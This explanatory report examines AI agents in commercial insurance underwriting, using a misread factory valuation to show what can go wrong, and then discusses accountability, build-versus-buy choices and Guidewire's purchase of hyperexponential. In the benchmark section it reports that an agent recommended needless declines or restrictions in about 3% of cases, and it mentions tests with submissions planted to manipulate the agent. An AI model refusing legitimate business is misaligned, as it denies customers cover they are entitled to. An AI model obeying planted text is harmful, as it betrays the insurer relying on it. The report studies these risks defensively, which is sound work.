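The underwriter's usual 10% discount reduces the quote to £3,240. The platform lists it as 90% adequate, but the true figure is 9%. Expected claims are still £21,600 a year, more than six times the premium.

The mistake also affects whether a person sees the case. If the insurer requires human review only for factories worth more than £10 million, this one goes through without it. *Governing the Edge* (Singh and Bhowmick, 2026) describes a prototype with a similar rule, which sends any property worth more than $10 million to a human. Ordinary code applies the rule, so this protection against large risks can fail only if the model has extracted the wrong value.

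Confidence scores catch some misreadings. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) reports that, on invented claims documents, the software's stated confidence was a good guide to how often it was right. But a submission has many fields, and if an agent has a 98% chance of reading each of 30 fields correctly, there is a 45% chance of at least one error, assuming the errors are independent.

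The insurer also needs checks that don't depend on the same reading. If the engineer's report gives the factory's floor area as 10,000 square metres, £2 million is only £200 per square metre, and a rule that refers anything below £800 per square metre would stop the quote. A minimum premium for all factories would be less useful, because £3,600 is the right price for a factory that really is worth £2 million. Stating the insured value on the quote is easy and gives the broker a chance to notice the mistake.

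The policies an insurer sells will contain more reading errors that make cover too cheap than errors that make it too expensive. If the model reads a factory's £20 million value as £200 million, the insurer declines the factory or quotes a price the customer refuses, but if it reads £2 million, the customer gladly accepts the low price. Unusually quick acceptances from brokers could be an early sign of underpricing.

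### Good risks that nobody reads

If a language model mistakes the forklift charging bay from the earlier example for battery storage, the broker gets a refusal within minutes. The insurer's results won't reveal this mistake, because the insurer never receives a claim from a factory it declined, whereas an underpriced factory may eventually produce a large one.

Snape put the issue for brokers in a headline about the Guidewire deal, "Faster quotes, faster declines?" Brokers could also get the same mistaken refusal from three insurers if all three use the same language model to read submissions and it misinterprets the charging bay.

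In its general guidance on workbenches, hyperexponential says triage "should be explainable and overridable". A declined or low-priority submission should have a visible reason, and any manual change should go into the decision record. The guidance, which was not a response to Snape, doesn't specify whether the broker should see the reason. Underwriters are unlikely to override a decline if they never open the file. But if the refusal included the fact behind it and a way to challenge it, the broker could explain that the batteries are in the forklifts.

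The insurer can also have underwriters read a random sample of declined submissions. Suppose the platform declines 2,000 submissions a year and underwriters find 5 good risks in a sample of 100. The best estimate is that the insurer turned away 100 good risks that year, though with a sample this small the true number could easily be anywhere from 40 to 220.

### The underwriter who approves everything

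Human review protects the insurer only if the reviewer is prepared to disagree with the agent. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) name over-reliance by underwriters as a risk of their experimental system. Underwriters using it spent five to ten minutes on a case, compared with an average of two hours when working fully manually.

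Roy and Singh recommend regular audits that compare how often underwriters accept the agent's recommendations with how often those recommendations are right. If the agent is right in 92 of 100 cases and the underwriter accepts 99, at least seven of the accepted recommendations are wrong. Someone has to work out the right answers independently, so these audits would be practical only for a sample of cases.

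A manager could also test underwriters by adding a few old files with known faults to the queue, such as a factory with a failed sprinkler inspection, and blocking those quotes from reaching a broker. An underwriter who approves most of them is not reviewing files carefully. The workload may be the cause, since someone who has to approve 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, which is too little time to read the engineer's report.

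### One wrong factor, hundreds of policies

Suppose an actuary means to raise the industry factor from 1.20 to 1.35 but types 1.25. The factory's technical price becomes £37,500 instead of £40,500, which nobody would find suspicious. If the insurer has 400 such factories and charges each the technical price, it loses £1.2 million of premium a year. Misreading £20 million as £2 million is a much more obvious mistake, but it costs about £29,000 on one policy.

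Rate adequacy won't expose the error, because the platform compares each premium with the same wrong technical price. A batch run could, because the results would show a 4.2% rise for factories instead of the 12.5% the actuary intended. The person who approves the release should write down the expected change before seeing the results. The insurer could also release the new version to one team first. The insurer's records would show which quotes used the wrong factor, but it would usually have to wait until renewal to correct the price of policies already sold.

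A language model can repeat the same mistake across many cases. Singh and Bhowmick set their extraction model to choose its most likely answer every time, which made the results of their strictest rules stable from run to run. That helps an auditor, but a model that reads "wet-pipe system, main hall only" as full sprinkler protection may do so in every report with that wording. Ten underwriters would probably not all make that mistake. When an underwriter corrects such a reading, the insurer should search its other cases for the same phrase.

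### When overrides become precedents

hx wants agents to apply an insurer's past exceptions and overrides to similar risks, and calls these decisions "a compounding asset". McKinsey also expects underwriting systems to refine their rules and recommendations continuously, using underwriters' decisions and claims experience. But an override may have been a mistake, or a concession that made sense only once.

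An agent could make the 20% factory discounts in the earlier referral example spread faster. Suppose the first five were concessions to one broker during a price war. If the agent cites them to support a sixth and the underwriter agrees, that discount goes into the record too. After a year there could be 50 precedents, 45 of which the agent suggested.

Correcting this from claims would be slow. If each factory has a 2% chance of a fire in a given year, there is a 90% chance that none of the original five has one in the first year, whether or not the discounts were sensible, so the bad precedents would probably look sound during that year.

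Ignoring overrides would waste useful knowledge, such as an experienced underwriter's reasons for charging more for old wiring. The insurer could instead have underwriters record a reason and an expiry date for each override. The platform could mark discounts that an agent suggested, so that they don't count as independent evidence. An actuary could then decide which overrides agents may use. hx says the reasoning should stay visible for review and audit, but does not explain how its agents would tell a good exception from a bad one.

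### How well do agents do in tests?

Researchers tested language models on underwriting and insurance documents in 2025 and 2026. None of the tests described here includes hx's own agents, so they show only how similar technology performs on similar work.

Snorkel AI, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, built one test with the help of professional underwriters. *Benchmarking agents in insurance underwriting environments* describes 300 tasks at an invented insurer, such as deciding whether a small business fits the insurer's appetite or what excess to offer. The models could search guidelines and databases, and had to question a simulated underwriter who gave at most two facts at a time. Accuracy across the 13 models ranged from 30% to about 90%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring highest.

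The researchers also ran the two most accurate models up to four times on each task, and the score fell by roughly 20% when a model had to be right every time. Models did worse when the answer depended on the insurer's own unusual rules. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was right on nearly all the least surprising tasks but only 66% of the most surprising ones. This supports hx's decision to put an insurer's rules in calculation engines instead of relying on a model to interpret them.

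Newer models have improved on these results. GPT-5.4 leads the final ranking on Snorkel AI's *SnorkelUnderwrite* page with 91%. The company has archived that test and replaced it with one in which models must make auditable decisions from incomplete evidence scattered across several places. The best model on the new test, Grok 4.7, succeeds on 30.5% of first attempts. The new test is much harder, so the lower score doesn't mean models have got worse. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists the replacement as proprietary, so outsiders can't easily judge how closely its tasks resemble a real submission.

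Roy and Singh used 500 cases from an earlier Snorkel dataset to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with a version in which a second agent criticised its draft.

| Measure | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, all 500 cases | 92% | 96% |
| Correct decisions, 150 complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Risky cases wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Cases with invented details | 11.3% | 3.8% |
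| Planted contradictions found | 13 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Cost of using the model, per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The first agent missed the contradiction and the critic caught it. The final check that hyperoperator runs against the engines would not catch such a contradiction, because an engine receives only the "no alcohol" entry, not the menu.

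Even with the critic, the system recommended needless declines or restrictions in about 3% of cases. Roy and Singh also tested 15 submissions containing text designed to manipulate the agent. None succeeded, but with so few attempts the true success rate could be as high as 18%. The researchers treat their results as an upper limit on performance at a real insurer, where documents are messier.

Singh and Bhowmick tested their prototype, which applies fixed rules, against a single prompt to Claude on only 20 invented cases. In the six cases where a strict rule required the system to stop, the prototype got all six right and Claude got five. Claude missed a courier driver's three serious driving violations and quoted a premium of $5,200. On ten cases that called for more judgement, however, the prototype got only four right and Claude got six. The prototype used a small model, Gemma 2, for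 much of that judgement, and its rules did not make up for the model's weakness.

Tests on documents also show large differences between models and types of field. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers tests on 1,000 insurance forms about individuals. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, read 93% of the structured text fields correctly but only 48% of the checkboxes. A much smaller model with extra training on such forms read 99% of the checkboxes correctly. Whether the factory has sprinklers is also a yes-or-no field, so an insurer should measure accuracy for each field that affects the price, not just an overall average.

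*Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) describes the easier task of extracting solvency ratios, discount rates and financial strength ratings for three large insurers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were correct in all 20 runs for each company. The cheaper GPT-5.4 mini matched them on the solvency ratios and discount rates but got the financial strength ratings right only 72% of the time. hx routes work between models, so its customers would want to know which fields it sends to the cheaper ones.

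### Who answers for a bad quote?

If the broker accepts £3,240 for the £20 million factory, the insurer is likely to be bound by the policy. The broker supplied the correct value, so the insurer would struggle to blame the customer. The insurer might have a claim against hx, depending on their contract, but it would still have to pay for a fire.

Inside the insurer, hx's "underwriter of record" is a clear answer when an underwriter has reviewed the quote. When the quote went straight through, responsibility has to lie with people who made decisions earlier. McKinsey advises insurers to decide in advance who is accountable. An insurer could divide the responsibility like this:

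| Failure | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| Insured value misread in a straight-through case | The manager who allowed that stage to run without review |
| Good factory declined | The owner of the appetite rule and its checks |
| Bad file approved | The underwriter, and the manager who set the workload |
| Wrong industry factor | The person who approved the release |
| Bad override reused | The person who allowed agents to use it as a precedent |

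When an MGA runs the platform, its agreement with the insurer should specify which stages it may run without review.

American insurers answer to state regulators, whose national association, the NAIC, has issued a model bulletin on AI. hyperexponential summarises it as requiring insurers to keep an inventory of their models and to have board-level accountability for AI. The bulletin takes effect only in states that adopt it, so an insurer has to check the rules in each state where it does business. The inventory should probably include the outside language models that read submissions as well as the insurer's own raters. It will be harder to keep up to date if hx switches between language models.

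Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives responsible for parts of a financial firm. According to hyperexponential, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority have confirmed this regime as the main way to hold people accountable. Regulators can take action against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. One bad quote would not necessarily be a breach, but if hundreds of misread values went through uncorrected, the responsible executive would need to show what checks existed and who looked at the results.

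For insurers at Lloyd's, hyperexponential says that a standard called MS2 requires governance over algorithms and the insurer's appetite for model risk, meaning how much harm from faulty models it will accept. An insurer could set a maximum number of serious pricing errors per 1,000 straight-through quotes and return to human review if it exceeds that. Each of hyperexponential's summaries of the three sets of rules is only one line long, so a compliance team would need to work from the rules themselves.

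The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI uses it lists as high-risk. For insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for individual people in life and health insurance. It does not cover a company's property or liability insurance, so pricing the factory's insurance falls outside it.

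## Could an insurer build this itself or buy it elsewhere?

An insurer is responsible for its quotes whichever software it uses, so it can choose between hx and the alternatives on cost and fit. It could keep its spreadsheets, build a platform in Python, connect a general AI model to its existing systems, or buy from another vendor. hyperexponential's *Build vs buy* describes the choice as a spectrum, and an insurer can combine building and buying. For instance, an insurer that buys hx still has its own actuaries write the raters.

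Akur8's *Unlocking the value in insurance pricing* (2023) says pricing teams hold strong opinions on whether to build or buy, often based on past experience or feeling. Akur8 sells pricing software, and much of the other published advice also comes from vendors.

### Keeping the spreadsheets

For an MGA with three raters and a dozen underwriters, Excel may be the right choice. It needs no engineers, and the MGA can remove much of the danger by keeping one locked master file, logging changes, and re-pricing ten standard risks after every change.

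The upkeep of spreadsheet raters grows with their number. If an actuary spends half a day a month on each one, collecting files and checking versions, three raters take a day and a half and forty take 20 days, which is a full-time job. Spreadsheets are also a poor choice when an insurer needs to see rate adequacy across all its business or prove which version priced a policy.

AI agents can help with the upkeep, but they still need supervision. The best agent Snorkel AI lists for MBABench 2.0 passed 15.8% of the benchmark's 101 expert-written tasks, which involve building financial models in spreadsheets.

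### Building in-house

The factory rater took five lines of Python, and free tools can store versions of it and run its tests. The insurer would still have to build the underwriters' screen, the permissions, the database of quotes, the audit trail and the connections to other systems. Carrier Management (2019) listed the staff an in-house AI platform needs, including product managers, software and data engineers, data scientists and operations experts.

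If the platform needs four engineers at £120,000 each, it costs £480,000 a year. That is £8,000 per rater for an insurer with 60 raters and £96,000 for one with five. If coding agents let two engineers do the same work, the smaller insurer still pays £48,000 per rater.

Coding agents probably reduce the cost of building a first version more than the cost of maintaining it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 self-contained computing tasks, the best model solved 88%, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). On SlopCode Bench, where the requirements keep changing, the best score Snorkel AI lists is 32%. The tests also differ in other ways, but an in-house team would face changing requirements every year. Bestow's *Build vs. Buy*, from another seller of insurance software, warns that AI makes it easy to start building and can hide the later work on data quality, regulation and maintenance.

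Duck Creek's *Build vs. Buy in Insurance* sets three conditions for building: the software gives the insurer a competitive advantage that existing products can't realistically provide, the insurer has a large and stable engineering team, and it will pay for upgrades indefinitely. Duck Creek sells insurance software, so it has a reason to make the conditions strict. The first is still useful, because software that reflects an insurer's own view of fire risk may win it business, unlike a login page.

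hx makes a similar case in hyperexponential's *The impact of delay costs on a build or buy decision*, where it warns of years spent recreating infrastructure. Its older guide, hyperexponential's *To Build or Buy?*, has more practical advice, which is to start with a minimal version and let users test it. An insurer could give a small team three months to put the factory rater in front of five underwriters. If the team is nowhere near finished by then, the insurer has found out cheaply that it should buy.

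Building makes most sense for a large insurer with dozens of raters and permanent engineers, or for a specialist whose pricing fits no existing product. But a large insurer may still choose to buy. Aviva considered building and then chose hx, although it decided before coding agents were very useful.

### A general AI model on top of existing systems

An insurer that already has a central rater could let a general model such as Claude or GPT read its submissions and call that rater. The price would still come from approved code, as it does in hx.

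The model is cheap to run. Roy and Singh's agent with a critic cost $0.55 a case, so 10,000 submissions a year would cost $5,500. The insurer would spend far more on staff to build the connections, check the results and retest old submissions whenever the model changes.

Suppliers of core systems are preparing for AI agents. Guidewire's chief executive, Mike Rosenbaum, has started to think of them as "first-party consumers" of its platform (Hughes, 2026, *Guidewire eyes AI agents as consumers of platform*). Duck Creek's new agent platform accepts agents that customers build and supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to use outside tools. Santhirasenan considers such standards meaningful but warns that connecting them well is difficult.

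This option suits an insurer that has a good rater and clear written rules, and mainly wants to answer brokers faster. The model can't apply a rule, such as one about lithium batteries, that the chief underwriter has never written down. An insurer that wants quotes to go out without review would also have to build approvals, limits and an audit trail, which make up much of a platform.

### Buying from another vendor

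Akur8, Earnix and Radar are best known for statistical pricing. Akur8 helps actuaries fit models to claims data and see how each factor affects the price. Earnix also models how customers respond to prices. Radar, from the consultancy WTW, covers both pricing analysis and live rating.

Sixfold reads submissions, scores their fit with the insurer's appetite, and has agents for research, referrals and follow-up questions to brokers, according to its *AI for Insurance Underwriters*. FinTech Global's *Sixfold launches AI Underwriter for P&C insurers* reports that Sixfold's newer AI Underwriter also identifies gaps in a submission and guides the underwriter to the next step. Guidewire took part in Sixfold's $30 million funding round, according to Coverager's *Sixfold raises $30 million Series B*. Nine months after the round closed, Guidewire agreed to buy hx.

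Send and Federato sell workbenches. Send's can use hx as its rater, so the two products need not compete. Federato's focuses on steering underwriters towards the risks the insurer wants in its portfolio. Artificial Labs sells underwriting and broking software for specialty and commercial insurance, and raised $45 million in a round announced by Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised it. Verisk offers an underwriting product for commercial property.

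Among the core-system suppliers, Duck Creek (2026) launched an Agentic Underwriting Workbench in April, whose agents take in, triage and enrich submissions. Insurers that already run Duck Creek's core systems can reuse their data and settings. hx will also belong to a core-system supplier once Guidewire completes its purchase. This is awkward for Santhirasenan because he has criticised "chimera products" that mix administration with underwriting tools.

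Which kind of product makes sense depends on what is holding the insurer back.

| The insurer's main problem | Product to look at first |
|---|---|
| It has thousands of similar policies and doubts its rating factors | Statistical pricing tool |
| Brokers wait days for a first answer | Submission-reading agent |
| Underwriters switch between many screens | Workbench |
| Staff retype agreed terms into the policy system | The core-system supplier's own tools |
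| Complex raters are slow to change and hard to compare | hx or an in-house pricing platform |

An insurer may need two of these tools. It could use Akur8 to find that the factory's industry factor should be 1.35, and hx to apply the new factor to every quote.

### The first 20% and the other 80%

Santhirasenan argues that most underwriting AI stops too early. In this account, start-ups concentrate on reading, triage and routing because they are easier, but these tasks are the first 20% of the work. The other 80% is pricing, risk assessment, underwriting rules and portfolio management. An insurer that speeds up only the first 20% makes decisions faster but no better.

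Sixfold claims that underwriters using its product work 50% faster and each bring in up to 30% more premium. If the extra policies are underpriced, the insurer will lose more money.

No measurement supports the split, though. It may be wrong as a description of how underwriters spend their time, since Duncan and colleagues described underwriters who spend longer gathering data than analysing it, but it is more plausible as a description of what affects profit. Marcus Ryu repeats the same percentages in the hyperoperator announcement, and Bestow applies them to building software, so they are better read as a figure of speech.

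Santhirasenan also says the cost of an error is bounded in the first 20%. The misread schedule in the previous section is a counterexample, because one wrong figure led the insurer to sell the factory's cover for 9% of its technical price.

An insurer can also buy reading and rating software from different companies. Sixfold's product can connect to an existing workbench or policy system, and an insurer with a good rater could use it only for reading. This division between products may not last. McKinsey expects AI to handle routine cases from intake through pricing to issuing the policy, which gives vendors that began with reading a reason to add the rest.

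### Are AI models interchangeable?

Santhirasenan then argues that the models are "broadly undifferentiated and swappable". If so, an insurer gains little by choosing the best one and should care more about the software around it.

*Benchmarking agents in insurance underwriting environments* tested 13 models with the same tools and rules, and their scores still ranged from 30% to 90%. *INS-ActBench* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2026) found that the differences between models depend on the task. It tested nine models on 12,050 questions made from the actuarial exam material of 16 professional associations. Five people with actuarial training answered a sample of 300 questions, offline but with textbooks, Excel and the statistical programming language R.

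| Correct answers | People | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial knowledge | 84% | 93% | 91% | 71% |
| Long case studies | 80% | 56% | 44% | 25% |
| Spreadsheet tasks | 79% | 68% | 55% | 30% |
| Tasks in R | 91% | 71% | 70% | 69% |

An insurer could use any of these three models for work in R with little difference in results, but the choice matters for work on spreadsheets. The case studies were especially hard because the scoring required a model to select every correct option and no wrong ones. Newer models have come out since.

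The leading models often have similar scores. On Snorkel AI's current underwriting test, the top three are within half a percentage point of one another. But the top model on that test, Grok 4.7, ranks only 22nd on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so an insurer would need to compare models on its own submissions before switching.

Santhirasenan also says models are improving slowly, or in some areas not at all, on hx's clients' tasks, but hx has not published its tests. On the first version of Snorkel AI's public underwriting test, OpenAI's o3 scored 77%, GPT-5 83% and GPT-5.4 91%. Newer models may have seen some of the public questions in training, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

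Santhirasenan's reason is that insurers' private data isn't in the models' training data. But a model can read an insurer's guidelines while it works. The models in Snorkel AI's test had to do this, and newer models did it better.

### Which parts of the software keep their value?

A model's harness is the software around it, including the instructions, the tools and the checks on the model's work. Santhirasenan gives two examples from outside insurance of how much a harness matters. One involves a coding agent, and the other an agent that answers questions about company data.

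The first is from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how the company raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model. The team told the agent to test its work, reminded it to check the task before finishing, and interrupted it when it kept editing the same file.

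On the slightly newer Terminal-Bench 2.1, changing the harness can affect scores as much as changing the model. With one standard harness, Vals AI measured 68.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 87.6% for the later Claude Opus 5.5, a gain of 19.1 points from the model alone. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% with that harness and 57.3% with OpenAI's own Codex, the same difference.

Trivedy expects many current guardrails to become unnecessary as models improve, and recommends tailoring a harness to each model. That makes models harder to swap than Santhirasenan suggests, because each switch requires some retuning.

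The second example supports a different lesson from the one hx draws. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, by the web software company Vercel, describes an agent that turns staff questions into database queries. Vercel replaced most of the agent's specialised tools with direct access to the files that define its data. The success rate rose from 80% to 100%, but the test had only five queries, so the simpler agent answered just one more correctly. Vercel concluded that "models are improving faster than your tooling can keep up". It also said the simpler agent worked only because the data files were already clear and consistent.

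An insurer can apply the same distinction to its own spending. Software that makes up for a model's weaknesses, such as a special tool for reading badly scanned schedules, may be worthless in a year. The industry factor of 1.35, the referral threshold and the record of who approved them keep their value because they are the insurer's own decisions. A better model can't work out from public data that the insurer raised the factor after a run of fires, and an auditor will still ask which version priced the factory.

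Santhirasenan is right on this point, but those rules and records belong to the insurer. hx stores the records and runs the rules, which a well-built in-house system could also do. The better argument for buying is upkeep. If regulators ask for a new field in every pricing record, hx can add it once for all its customers, while each in-house team has to do the work itself. In return, the customer accepts hx's priorities and may wait a long time for a feature that few others want.

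An insurer that buys the platform can depend less on the vendor by keeping its formulas in plain Python, separate from code that works only on hx. Once a year, it could export the factory rater, run it on another system and check that it returns the same price.

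## How was the company funded, and what is Guidewire paying for?

Insurers that run their raters on hx depend on its owners, who until now have been the founders, the staff and a few venture capital firms. Guidewire agreed on 27 October 2026 to buy all the shares, and on 3 December it still expected to complete the purchase that month.

### From Lloyd's to the Series B

Santhirasenan, a former pricing actuary, started hx with a co-founder in 2017. Two years later the company joined the Lloyd's Lab, an accelerator programme that gave it advice and introductions to specialty insurers. During the programme, hx moved insurers' existing models into Renew.

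Highland Europe backed hx's Series A funding round in 2021. Battery Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz then took part in a $73 million Series B, which helped hx expand in the United States. hx has raised nearly $90 million in all, about four-fifths of it in the Series B.

Marcus Ryu, the Battery partner who co-founded Guidewire, joined hx's board. That connection may have helped the two companies start talking, but the price also had to satisfy hx's other shareholders.

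The base price of $1.7 billion is about 19 times what hx raised. Investors' return will be lower because founders and employees also own shares. Suppose an investor paid $73 million for 20% of the company, and later share grants to staff reduced that stake to 18%. It would now be worth $306 million, just over four times the investment. Someone who bought earlier at a lower share price would earn a higher return.

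### The terms of the sale

The $1.7 billion (£1.27 billion) is in cash, according to Hughes's *Guidewire pays £1.2bn for Hyperexponential* (2026). Guidewire will pay up to $400 million more if recurring revenue reaches certain targets.

The amount Guidewire pays at closing may differ a little from $1.7 billion. EconoTimes' *Guidewire Agrees to Buy hyperexponential for Up to $2.1 Billion* (2026) lists adjustments for cash, debt, working capital and "certain retention amounts", which are probably payments to persuade staff to stay. Typically, if hx had $30 million in the bank and owed $5 million, the price would rise by $25 million. Working capital is roughly what customers owe the company minus what it owes suppliers. Buyers adjust for it so that sellers can't raise the price by leaving bills unpaid until after the sale.

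Reports differ on whether the purchase has closing conditions. *Guidewire to buy hyperexponential for USD $1.7 billion* (Lagonsin, 2026) says that closing is subject to customary conditions. EconoTimes, citing Guidewire's filing with the US financial regulator, reported that the purchase has no closing conditions and does not depend on the loan that will help pay for it. The filing is the better authority. The loan itself has some customary conditions, which may explain the confusion. If the banks failed to lend, Guidewire would still owe hx's shareholders the full price.

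### How the extra $400 million works

An earn-out is a payment that depends on results after a sale. It helps when the buyer and seller disagree about how fast a company will grow. If hx's owners thought it was worth $2.1 billion and Guidewire thought $1.7 billion, Guidewire could pay the lower figure now and the rest only if hx grows enough.

Press reports don't include hx's targets, so the table uses invented ones. In the middle column, the payment rises linearly as hx's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its subscriptions, grows from $80 million to $120 million. In the last column, Guidewire pays the full amount if ARR reaches $120 million and nothing if it doesn't.

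| hx's ARR on the test date | Proportional earn-out | All-or-nothing earn-out |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | nil | nil |
| $100 million | $200 million | nil |
| $119 million | $390 million | nil |
| $120 million | $400 million | $400 million |

Under the proportional version, each extra $1 million of ARR earns the sellers $10 million. They would gain even if they signed a customer at a loss or let it cancel after a year, as long as the contract counted on the test date. Under the all-or-nothing version, they would have less reason to sign such contracts if ARR were $90 million, but a strong reason if it were $119 million. A careful buyer would therefore define ARR strictly, for example by excluding contracts that customers can cancel at short notice.

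The two sides also need a rule for dividing the price of a bundle between products. Suppose Guidewire normally charges an insurer $3 million a year for a core system and $1 million for hx, and offers both for $3.2 million. Hx's share is $0.8 million if Guidewire spreads the discount proportionally, but $0.2 million if it takes the whole discount off hx. Under the proportional earn-out, that choice would change the sellers' payment by $6 million.

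After closing, Guidewire will also decide how many salespeople hx has and which products they promote. Sellers in this position often ask the buyer to promise not to run the business in a way that prevents the earn-out from being paid.

Guidewire also made part of its payment conditional when it bought the cyber-risk modelling firm Cyence in 2017 for about $275 million, partly in its own shares. Wilson Sonsini's *Cyence to be Acquired by Guidewire Software* (2017), from the law firm that advised Cyence, says that about 260,000 of the 1.6 million shares were deferred and depended partly on retention. At the deal's implied value of roughly $78 a share, the deferred shares were worth $20 million, or 7% of the purchase price. The conditional portion of the hx deal is much larger, at up to 19% of the price.

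The hx deal is more than six times as large as the Cyence deal, before the earn-out. Because Guidewire is paying in cash, its shareholders keep their full percentage of the company. But they also bear the whole loss if hx disappoints, whereas Cyence's owners shared some of that risk through the Guidewire stock they received.

### A billion-dollar loan

Guidewire plans to borrow $1 billion from Bank of America and Citibank and pay the rest, about $700 million before adjustments, from its own cash.

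secwatch.observer gives the repayment terms. The loan matures on 2 December 2029, and Guidewire has to repay 5% a year, starting after the fifth full quarter following closing. If the deal closes in December 2026, that quarter ends in April 2028. Guidewire would then repay $50 million a year for a little over a year and a half, so more than $900 million would still be outstanding when the loan came due.

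The new loan matures exactly five years after Guidewire signed a $300 million revolving credit agreement, which works like an overdraft (Guidewire, 2024). The agreement allows additional term loans, so the new loan is probably an extension of it.

Guidewire also issued $690 million of convertible notes, bonds that can turn into shares, in October 2024 (Guidewire, 2024). They are due in 2029. If they are still outstanding and don't convert, the company will have to repay or refinance about $1.6 billion in total that year. If it refinances, as companies routinely do, the interest rate will depend on how well its business, including hx, is doing then.

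### What does the price imply about hx's revenue?

The headline terms omit hx's revenue but include a forecast from which it can be estimated. Guidewire expects the purchase to add at least 6.5 percentage points to its ARR growth in fiscal 2027, which ends on 31 July 2027. StockStory's *GWRE Q2 Deep Dive* (2026) puts Guidewire's ARR at $1.24 billion for the last quarter of fiscal 2026.

$1.24 billion × 6.5% = $80.6 million of ARR

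$1.7 billion ÷ $80.6 million = 21.1

On this estimate, Guidewire is paying about 21 times hx's ARR, though neither company has confirmed that figure. Guidewire said "at least" 6.5 points, so hx's ARR may be higher than estimated and the multiple lower. But the forecast probably includes customers hx will sign between the announcement and July 2027. If so, hx's ARR was lower when the companies agreed the price, and the multiple was higher.

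| Assumption | hx's ARR | Base price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| hx adds exactly 6.5 points | $81 million | 21 |
| hx adds 8 points | $99 million | 17 |
| hx adds 6.5 points by July 2027, growing 40% a year until then | $63 million in October 2026 | 27 |

Guidewire pays the full $2.1 billion only if hx grows, so it is misleading to describe that price as 26 times $81 million. Under the invented targets, hx would have $120 million of ARR by the time Guidewire paid in full, and $2.1 billion would be 17.5 times that.

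hx is a British company and files public accounts at Companies House. These are a useful check on the estimate, though a growing company's past revenue should be lower than its current ARR. For example, if hx signs a customer for $1.2 million a year one month before its financial year ends, its ARR rises by $1.2 million immediately, but that year's revenue rises by only about $100,000.

The $81 million estimate also gives a rough idea of what insurers pay. hx links more than $75 billion of premium to its platform, so insurers would pay on average about $1.07 per $1,000 of premium, or £35 on the factory's £32,400 policy. hx doesn't necessarily charge by premium, and a small MGA probably pays a higher rate than Aviva does.

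### How fast would hx have to grow?

If hx's annual revenue stayed at $81 million and it eventually kept 30% of that as profit, it would earn about $24 million a year. Guidewire would need about 70 years to earn back its $1.7 billion, so the price makes sense only if hx grows a great deal.

From fiscal 2028, Guidewire expects hx to add at least 1.5 percentage points to its organic ARR growth (growth from selling more subscriptions). The 6.5 points for fiscal 2027 are inorganic because they come from buying contracts hx already has, which Guidewire can count as growth only once.

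If Guidewire's own ARR grows by 15% in fiscal 2027, the combined company would start fiscal 2028 with about $1.51 billion in ARR, including hx's, and 1.5% of that is $23 million. If the forecast means that hx's new subscriptions will add 1.5 points to growth, hx has to grow by 28% that year.

The forecast could also mean that the combined company will grow 1.5 points faster than Guidewire would alone. If Guidewire's own business is still growing at 15%, hx would need to grow by 43%, because only its growth above 15% raises the combined rate.

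The table shows what each rate would lead to if hx kept it up for five years.

| Growth a year | ARR in July 2032 | Base price as a multiple of that ARR | Yearly profit at a 30% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $81 million | 21 | $24 million |
| 28% | $277 million | 6.1 | $83 million |
| 43% | $482 million | 3.5 | $145 million |

Few companies keep growing at 43% for five years, but the table leaves out any extra core systems that Guidewire sells because it owns hx.

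### Guidewire's results on 3 December

Guidewire (2026) reported its first results since the announcement on 3 December, for the quarter ended 31 October. ARR had reached $1.26 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Guidewire Q1 2027* (2026) reports revenue of $381 million, up about 15% from a year earlier, and adjusted earnings of $0.90 a share, compared with the $0.72 analysts expected.

Guidewire's shares fell anyway. Its full-year guidance of $1.70 billion to $1.72 billion, presumably for revenue, leaves out hx, and it expects the purchase to reduce its adjusted operating income by roughly $15 million. 24/7 Wall St. suggests that investors were weighing this reduction and the cost of combining the two companies. But the same results included guidance for the rest of the business, so the fall doesn't show which news investors disliked.

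The $15 million drag is the best published clue to hx's profitability. Guidewire would own hx for about seven and a half months of the fiscal year, so if the whole drag came from hx spending more than it earned, hx would be losing $24 million a year, or 30% of its estimated ARR. Some of the drag may be the cost of joining the two companies' systems, which would make hx's own loss smaller. Losses are normal for a young software company that is hiring ahead of its sales.

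The drag is small for Guidewire, which earned $111 million of adjusted operating income in the quarter to July alone. But that figure excludes interest. At an assumed rate of 6%, interest on the new loan would be $60 million a year, or about $37 million between closing and July. Guidewire will also stop earning interest on the cash it spends.

24/7 Wall St. also links the quarter's negative free cash flow to the acquisition. Guidewire signed the deal only four days before the quarter ended, so the purchase can account for little of that outflow beyond advisers' fees.

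### What does Guidewire get?

Guidewire (2026) presented the purchase as a way to lead the move to "agentic underwriting". hx was already a member of PartnerConnect, Guidewire's programme for outside software firms, so Guidewire could have offered its customers a connection to hx without spending $1.7 billion. Owning hx also lets Guidewire collect hx's subscription revenue, decide what its engineers build next and prevent a competitor from buying the company.

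Guidewire can also sell hx's platform to its own customers. More than 570 property and casualty insurers in 44 countries use Guidewire's software, according to Claims Journal's *Guidewire Buying UK Insurance AI Firm Hyperexponential* (2026), while hx counted more than 40 enterprise customers in 2025. If hx's customers pay an average of $1.5 million a year, 15 new ones, under 3% of Guidewire's customers, would bring in the $23 million needed for fiscal 2028. Many of Guidewire's customers insure mainly homes and cars, though, and have little use for a rater built for factories and ships. hx's existing customers can also buy more of the platform, as Aviva has.

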